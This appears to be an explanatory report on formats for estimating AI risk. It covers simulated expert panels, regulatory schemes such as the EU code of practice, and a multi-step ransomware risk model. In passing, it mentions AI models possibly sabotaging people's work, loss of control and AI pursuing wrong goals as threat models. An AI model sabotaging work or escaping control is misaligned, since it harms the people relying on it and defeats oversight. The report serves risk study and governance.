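The most likely score is 4. The weighted score is 0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.20 × 3 + 0.40 × 4 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.7. Two answers with the same most likely score can have different weighted scores, so the developer can rank them and choose a cut-off between them.

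Merdjanovska and colleagues tested this kind of weighting on stated confidence, not on harm grades. It increased the number of distinct values per dataset from at most 12 to at least 630. On one dataset, reaching 98% accuracy would have meant setting aside 40% of the answers with the plain numbers and 28% with the weighted ones.

Like any mean of ordinal ratings, the weighted score assumes that the steps between ratings are equal, and it can hide a split between the two ends of the scale. For severity, it is safer to keep all five probabilities. The 0.25 on the top score is still only the probability that the model writes "5", not a 25% chance of extreme harm.

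### Simulated expert panels

A Delphi study with human experts typically takes three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, replace the experts with AI models. Five copies of a model each get a different role, such as malware analyst or compliance officer, and give an estimate with reasons. Another copy handles the feedback between rounds. The method could supply numbers for quantitative models of AI risk. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts as one of the obstacles to such modeling.

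Nobody can observe the true values of most quantities in these models, such as the chance that a criminal with AI help succeeds in writing a certain kind of malware. Lorenz and Fritz therefore argue that a reliable method should be accurate on similar quantities that people can check, and that its estimates should improve when it gets relevant evidence. They treat agreement with human experts and sensible written reasons only as supporting evidence.

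For the first condition, they used the success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one agent's result and asked the panel to estimate it from the others. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by about 5 points on average. Guessing the average of the other agents would have been off by 12 to 20 points. On one benchmark, much of the correlation came from knowing that some types of task are easier than others, and the correlation within each type was only about 0.7.

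In the second condition, Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, and the correlation on the Cybench benchmark fell from 0.97 to −0.22. The panels clearly used the evidence, but their stated uncertainty was less reliable. The simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

These tests involve estimating one agent's score from a list of similar agents' scores, which is much easier than estimating the chance of an unprecedented attack, the kind of question the method is meant for.

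Malcolm Murray and others asked two panels of cybersecurity experts how likely an attacker was to create malware with the help of AI models of increasing ability. Like the experts, the simulated panels gave higher estimates for more capable models. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first human panel's by 5 points on average. The two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1's estimates must have been at least 11 points away from the second panel's.

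In a study of ransomware, both simulated panels estimated ransoms that were much too low. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the product of these figures, $165,000, although the question was about the amount paid by victims who pay. When Lorenz and Fritz made this explicit in the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. An ambiguous question can mislead nearly a whole simulated panel in the same direction, but the organisers can find the cause in the written reasons and rerun the study cheaply.

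The panels did worst on distant or open-ended quantities. For the ice sheets' contribution to sea level by 2050 under strong warming, both models' medians were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120. The two models' estimates for 2300 differed by a factor of 2.6. Estimating the risk of AI catastrophe is more like answering these questions than like filling in a missing benchmark score.

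### How many opinions is a panel of models?

Giving the same model different personas adds little independence. In the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points on average in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After one round of feedback, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. A simulated panel's final agreement therefore mostly shows that its members are the same model. Lorenz and Fritz consider the first-round spread and the disagreement between models better signs of uncertainty.

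Using several models helps less than one might hope, because they learn from similar text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If n forecasters make equally large errors with a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average, as a share of one forecaster's error, is

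√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If people's errors have a correlation of 0.2, averaging three people's judgments reduces the typical error by 32%. If models' errors have a correlation of 0.77, averaging three models' judgments reduces it by 8%, and averaging 241 models' judgments reduces it by only 12%.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that averaging models helped even less with rough numerical estimates. On three of its four datasets, averaging 14 or 15 models barely reduced their bias, though it would have cut the bias to about a quarter if their errors had been independent. Choosing more accurate models may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that such models' errors were more strongly correlated.

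### Asking models about AI risk itself

This is a reason to be careful with the agreement Kauk found. The middle 90% of his 241 models put the risk of extinction or a similar loss of human power between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of AI researchers ranged from 0% to 70%. The models' narrow range does not necessarily mean that the answer is well established, because 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like, and more models may have relied on such sources without mentioning them.

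The answers vary somewhat with the model. Kauk's analysis puts a typical model's estimate at 7.0% if the model costs $0.03 per million input tokens and at 13.2% if it costs $16. More expensive models are usually more capable, which may explain their higher estimates, but their training could also differ. Longer reasoning barely changed a model's estimate, though it raised the upper end of its range. Single answers are also fairly noisy. Their reliability was 0.54, compared with 0.85 for the average of five answers, on a scale where 1 means no random variation between attempts.

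Kauk used one English prompt and one format, so his results can't show whether models would give far lower answers in a "1 in X" format, as the American public did. Models' ratings of their own reliability did not adjust properly when Dai and Wang changed the rating range, which gives some reason to expect a difference between formats.

Researchers could easily run a direct test by asking the same models for a percentage and for "1 in X", each with and without examples of rare events, as well as for a likelihood word and a rating from 1 to 5. Unlike a person, a model can start each version afresh, so it could answer all of them without one answer affecting the next. At Kauk's prices, each version would cost about $35. The results would show how much the format changes models' answers, though people might respond differently.

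## How does the format reach laws, thresholds and company decisions?

A company that sells one of the most advanced AI models in the European Union can report the model's risks in almost any of the formats described so far. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, is a voluntary way for these companies to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Companies that sign it must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each "systemic risk", such as AI-assisted cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. They may express the estimate as a "risk score, risk matrix, probability distribution, or in other adequate formats".

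| Kind of estimate | Example in the code | What a regulator could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Score in words | "moderate" or "critical" | Rank one company's risks, if it uses the words consistently |
| Matrix in words | Probability "unlikely", impact "high" | See likelihood and severity separately |
| Matrix in numbers | "X-Y%" and "X-Y EUR damage" | Work out the highest and lowest expected damage and compare them with a limit |

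Companies have to estimate how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, but they may report the result as a single word. "Moderate" could then mean a likely nuisance or an unlikely disaster. A numeric estimate is more useful, though still rough. For example, a 1–5% chance of €1 billion to €10 billion in damage means an expected loss between €10 million and €500 million.

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls the requirements on modelling and estimating risk a major advance on current practice. That seems fair, since companies now have to consider how likely a harm is as well as what their models can do. But a company can meet these requirements without publishing or even calculating a probability. The code also calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and Jackson and colleagues report that experts don't agree on what these are.

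Probabilities are also optional when a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. For the main systemic risks, the company must set measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and it may add risk estimates to them. It must leave a safety margin in case, for example, tests failed to bring out a model's full abilities. It must also take its risk analysis into account, but the code sets no maximum acceptable probability. Companies may also use probability distributions to forecast when one of their models will exceed the highest tier reached so far.

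### Other official schemes

The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, leaves the choice of format even more open. It is voluntary, defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, and allows both qualitative and quantitative methods. It does not set a tolerable level of risk. Saeri and colleagues note that organisations using the framework are expected to prioritise risks because their resources are limited. This requires only a ranking, so a rating scale may be enough.

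Laws sometimes put a number on severity but not on likelihood. California's Senate Bill 53, as Jackson and colleagues summarize it, requires developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic risks, defined as those that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Two companies could disagree about whether a 1 in 10,000 chance is "plausible". US aviation rules do set a number for likelihood. Murray and colleagues cite a requirement that failures that would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

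The UK's National Risk Register falls between these approaches, with five likelihood bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. The upper bands are too wide to show some large changes. The Delphi study's figure for dangerous AI capabilities is 21.5% without mitigations and 12% with them. Both are in the 5–25% band, so an official who saw only the band would not know that the mitigations had helped. With mitigations, all 24 risks in the study would fall in that band.

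### Capability levels in company frameworks

Developers' safety frameworks mostly use ordered levels of capability, with safeguards that apply once a model reaches each level. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" capability if it could open up unprecedented new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but its definitions of the levels don't specify how likely that harm has to be.

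Murray and colleagues cite the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and object that they all set thresholds for capabilities, which are a source of risk, rather than for risk itself. Two models that are equally good at writing malware would be at the same capability level but pose very different risks if one were available to a hundred vetted researchers and the other to anyone. Two abilities that each fall below a threshold could also be dangerous in combination.

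Capability levels have an advantage over risk estimates because testers can check today whether a model can do a task, while estimating risk also requires guesses about attackers, victims and defences. But a level is hard to apply if its wording is vague. Jackson and colleagues point out that a phrase like "meaningful uplift", used for AI that helps people make biological weapons, identifies the right concern but is too vague to enforce consistently.

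Companies have also described the remaining risk in words. In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on whether its Claude models might sabotage people's work in ways that contribute to a catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Two outside reviewers could both agree with that conclusion even if one put the risk at 1 in 100 and the other at 1 in 100,000.

### Calculating the risk of a cyberattack

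Murray and colleagues want companies and regulators to estimate the harm itself. For each scenario, such as criminals using ransomware against small businesses, they multiply four factors:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

For the ransomware scenario, they first estimated an attacker's chance of success at each step without help from AI. Three of the steps were as follows.

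| Step | Low estimate | Best estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the attacker's code on the victim's machines | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gain an administrator's powers | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Collect confidential files | 75% | 90% | 95% |

Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so the chance of completing all three is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 31.5%. Multiplying the low estimates gives 3.75%, and multiplying the high ones gives 77%. The team runs simulations instead of just multiplying the ends of the ranges because all three steps are unlikely to be at the same extreme. The ranges are wide because the evidence is poor, and the team attached a warning about weak sources to every step.

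When an attacker has several alternative routes, the chance of getting in is one minus the chance that every route fails. If a deceptive email works 30% of the time and an unpatched program gives access 20% of the time, and the two are independent, the chance of getting in is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. The calculation omits routes that nobody thought of, which makes the estimate too low.

The next stage links these numbers to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for AI models. Experts look at one task and imagine a model that can solve it more than nine times in ten, but can't solve any harder task that often. They then estimate how likely an attacker with access to that model would be to complete a given step. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and the team fits a curve to the results to get estimates for models with scores in between.

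Suppose the experts think a model would raise the chance of running the code from 50% to 60% and the chance of gaining administrator privileges from 70% to 80%. The team would leave the third step at 90%, because it does not re-estimate steps that already succeed more than 85% of the time. The chance of completing all three steps would rise from 31.5% to 43.2%, a relative increase of 37%. If the model also raises the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per success by 20% each, expected damage becomes 1.37 × 1.2³, or about 2.4 times as high. Several modest effects can therefore combine into a large one, which someone looking at each capability separately might miss.

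*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack. In seven of them, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of the time than without AI. Several factors contributed to the increase, because AI helped with both the number and the quality of attacks. The team advises against basing decisions on the exact figures, which it published so that experts could pinpoint where they disagree.

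Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of the attacks, and the team used AI models to simulate experts and produce estimates on a larger scale. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't go above 100%. The simulated experts' estimates of total risk were lower than the human experts', and the gap grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. A company could therefore bring its estimate below a limit by replacing human experts with simulated ones, especially when assessing the most capable systems.

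The team also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice bad numbers. It replaced three of the twelve probabilities in the ransomware scenario with false ones, gave false reasons for them, and warned the reviewer that it might have done this. He objected to all three. For running the attacker's code, he suggested 60% instead of the false 85%; the original figure was 50%. This is mildly encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, and he was looking for errors. The team published only his comments on the false figures, so the test doesn't show how often he would have objected to genuine ones.

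### Objections from the 2026 workshop

Jackson and colleagues describe what 22 experts at a workshop thought of such methods. Malcolm Murray, who leads the work on the cyber models, co-wrote the paper, so the criticism does not come from hostile outsiders.

The first difficulty is finding experts to ask, because few understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons, and those who do are expensive. Murray and colleagues say a single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from its experts. Forecasters or AI models could fill some of the gap, but the workshop's participants were unsure whether good general forecasters could judge such technical questions. Using AI models would be circular, because the systems estimating the risk would be the same kind as those creating it.

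Errors also multiply along the chain. If an expert overestimates each of twelve steps by a tenth, the final probability is about three times too high (1.1¹² ≈ 3.1). Adding detail makes each question easier to answer but adds more estimates that could be wrong, and participants feared that a very detailed model would give a false sense of accuracy. They also warned that small changes in uncertain inputs can sometimes overturn a model's conclusions.

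Ignoring correlation between the steps causes a less obvious error. Suppose an attack has three steps and nobody knows how capable the attacker's AI is. If it is strong, each step has a 90% chance of success, and if it is weak, each has a 10% chance. The two cases are equally likely, so each step has a 50% chance overall. Someone who treats the steps as independent calculates the attack's chance of success as 0.5³, or 12.5%. The correct answer is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, which is 36.5%.

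Experts can avoid this error by assuming, as instructed, that the earlier steps succeeded, but this is easy to forget. The first success suggests that the AI is strong, so they should put the second step at 82% and the third at 89%. Multiplying 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 then gives the right answer. Modelling every connection explicitly soon becomes impractical, because five quantities have ten pairs and ten quantities have 45. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out some connections, such as the likelihood that more criminals would try an attack if it became easier.

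The most important objection for regulation is that the scenarios cover only part of the danger. Workshop participants thought that many current estimates are lower bounds. A lower bound can show that a company has exceeded a limit but can't show that it is within one. If the modelled attacks would cause $2 billion of expected damage a year and the limit is $1 billion, the company is over it. If they would cause $0.5 billion, the company might still be over the limit, because the attacks left out of the model could add more than another $0.5 billion.

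Participants still favoured using numbers, but suggested building several models with different assumptions and looking for results that hold in all of them. Two models' estimates of yearly damage might differ by a factor of ten, even though both rank the same safeguard as the one that would reduce it most. That shared result helps in choosing between safeguards, but not in deciding whether the total damage is tolerable.

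### Is 10% too high?

Saeri and colleagues write that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", and that such a risk would probably trigger mandatory measures. They cite two frameworks, both American guidelines on dam safety. Under the US Bureau of Reclamation's guidelines, the case for action gets stronger once a dam's chance of failing exceeds about 1 in 10,000 a year, or about 0.05% over five years. A 10% chance is about 200 times higher.

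The dam guidelines therefore support calling 10% intolerable, but they give no reason to draw the line there, because 1% would also be far too high for a dam. The comparison is also loose because engineers can inspect a dam and study past failures, while the Delphi figures are averages of what experts believe. The study's definition of catastrophe also includes financial and political harms, which a limit on dam failures doesn't cover.

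Small changes in the study's severity categories could move risks across 10%, but how much that matters depends on the limit a regulator chooses. If the regulator adopted something like the dam standard, such changes would hardly matter, because the lowest of the 24 estimates, at just over 5%, is about 100 times that limit. The regulator would mainly worry about whether the experts' beliefs are anywhere near the truth, which is also why Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments acting on such numbers.

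If the regulator made 10% the legal limit, the definition of a catastrophe could determine whether the mandatory measures apply. The experts' average for false information was 12.8%. Suppose 3 of those percentage points came from scenarios with losses between $100 billion and $200 billion. Raising the financial threshold for a catastrophe to $200 billion would lower the average to 9.8%, and the measures would no longer apply, although nothing about AI had changed. The answer format could have as large an effect if dividing points among five levels leads experts to make the shares more equal.

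The regulator would also need a rule for uncertainty, because the confidence interval for false information (8.9–18.1%) includes 10%. The regulator would step in if the rule required only the average to be above 10%, but not if it required the whole interval to be. The interval also understates the uncertainty, because it reflects how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts, not how wrong all of them might be.

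With pragmatic mitigations, the estimated chance of a catastrophe was 9% from AI systems pursuing the wrong goals and 11% from inequality and unemployment. Under a strict 10% limit, only the second risk would trigger compulsory measures. A regulator could reduce this problem by making duties increase gradually with the estimate, so that 9% and 11% lead to similar requirements. It should also fix the definition of the event, the deadline, the assumptions about policy and the rule for combining answers before anyone gives an estimate. Otherwise, a company that dislikes the result could argue for whichever choices bring the estimate below the limit.

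### Who can check the answer?

One argument for numbers is that they make forecasters more accountable. Murray and colleagues give the example of a risk model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage. If recorded damage then stays flat, someone should review the model. A prediction that damage will increase "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong.

The check is weaker than it sounds, as Murray and colleagues partly acknowledge, because AI models and patterns of attack are both changing quickly. Damage might stay flat, for example, because defenders improved. The team therefore also wants to publish predictions before experiments that compare how well people do a task with and without AI. Those experiments can test single steps of a risk model within months, but not the total.

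A numerical limit also gives companies a reason to skew their estimates. If the limit is 10%, a company can arrive at 9.9% by leaving out scenarios or choosing less worried experts. The workshop's participants wanted separate organisations to help build a risk model and to audit it. Some thought developers should produce the first version and outside evaluators should challenge it with their own information. Participants also suggested legal protection for those who disclose a risk in good faith before they have fixed it. Without it, a company's lawyers might reasonably prefer "low" to "3%", because the number would be easier to quote in court.

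Words leave more of the decision to whoever interprets them. This can be appropriate when the evidence is weak, since an official who knows only that a risk deserves attention would be inventing a figure if she wrote 7%. But it also lets a company call a risk "moderate" two years in a row even if the risk has tripled in between. A wide range, such as 0.1–20%, would also reflect the weak evidence, and a regulator could still see that the upper end is above the limit.

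Capability levels are in some ways easier to check than either. If a company says its model can't complete a certain kind of cyberattack, an outside tester with access to the model can try to prove the claim wrong before release, but nobody can do the same for a claim that the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%.
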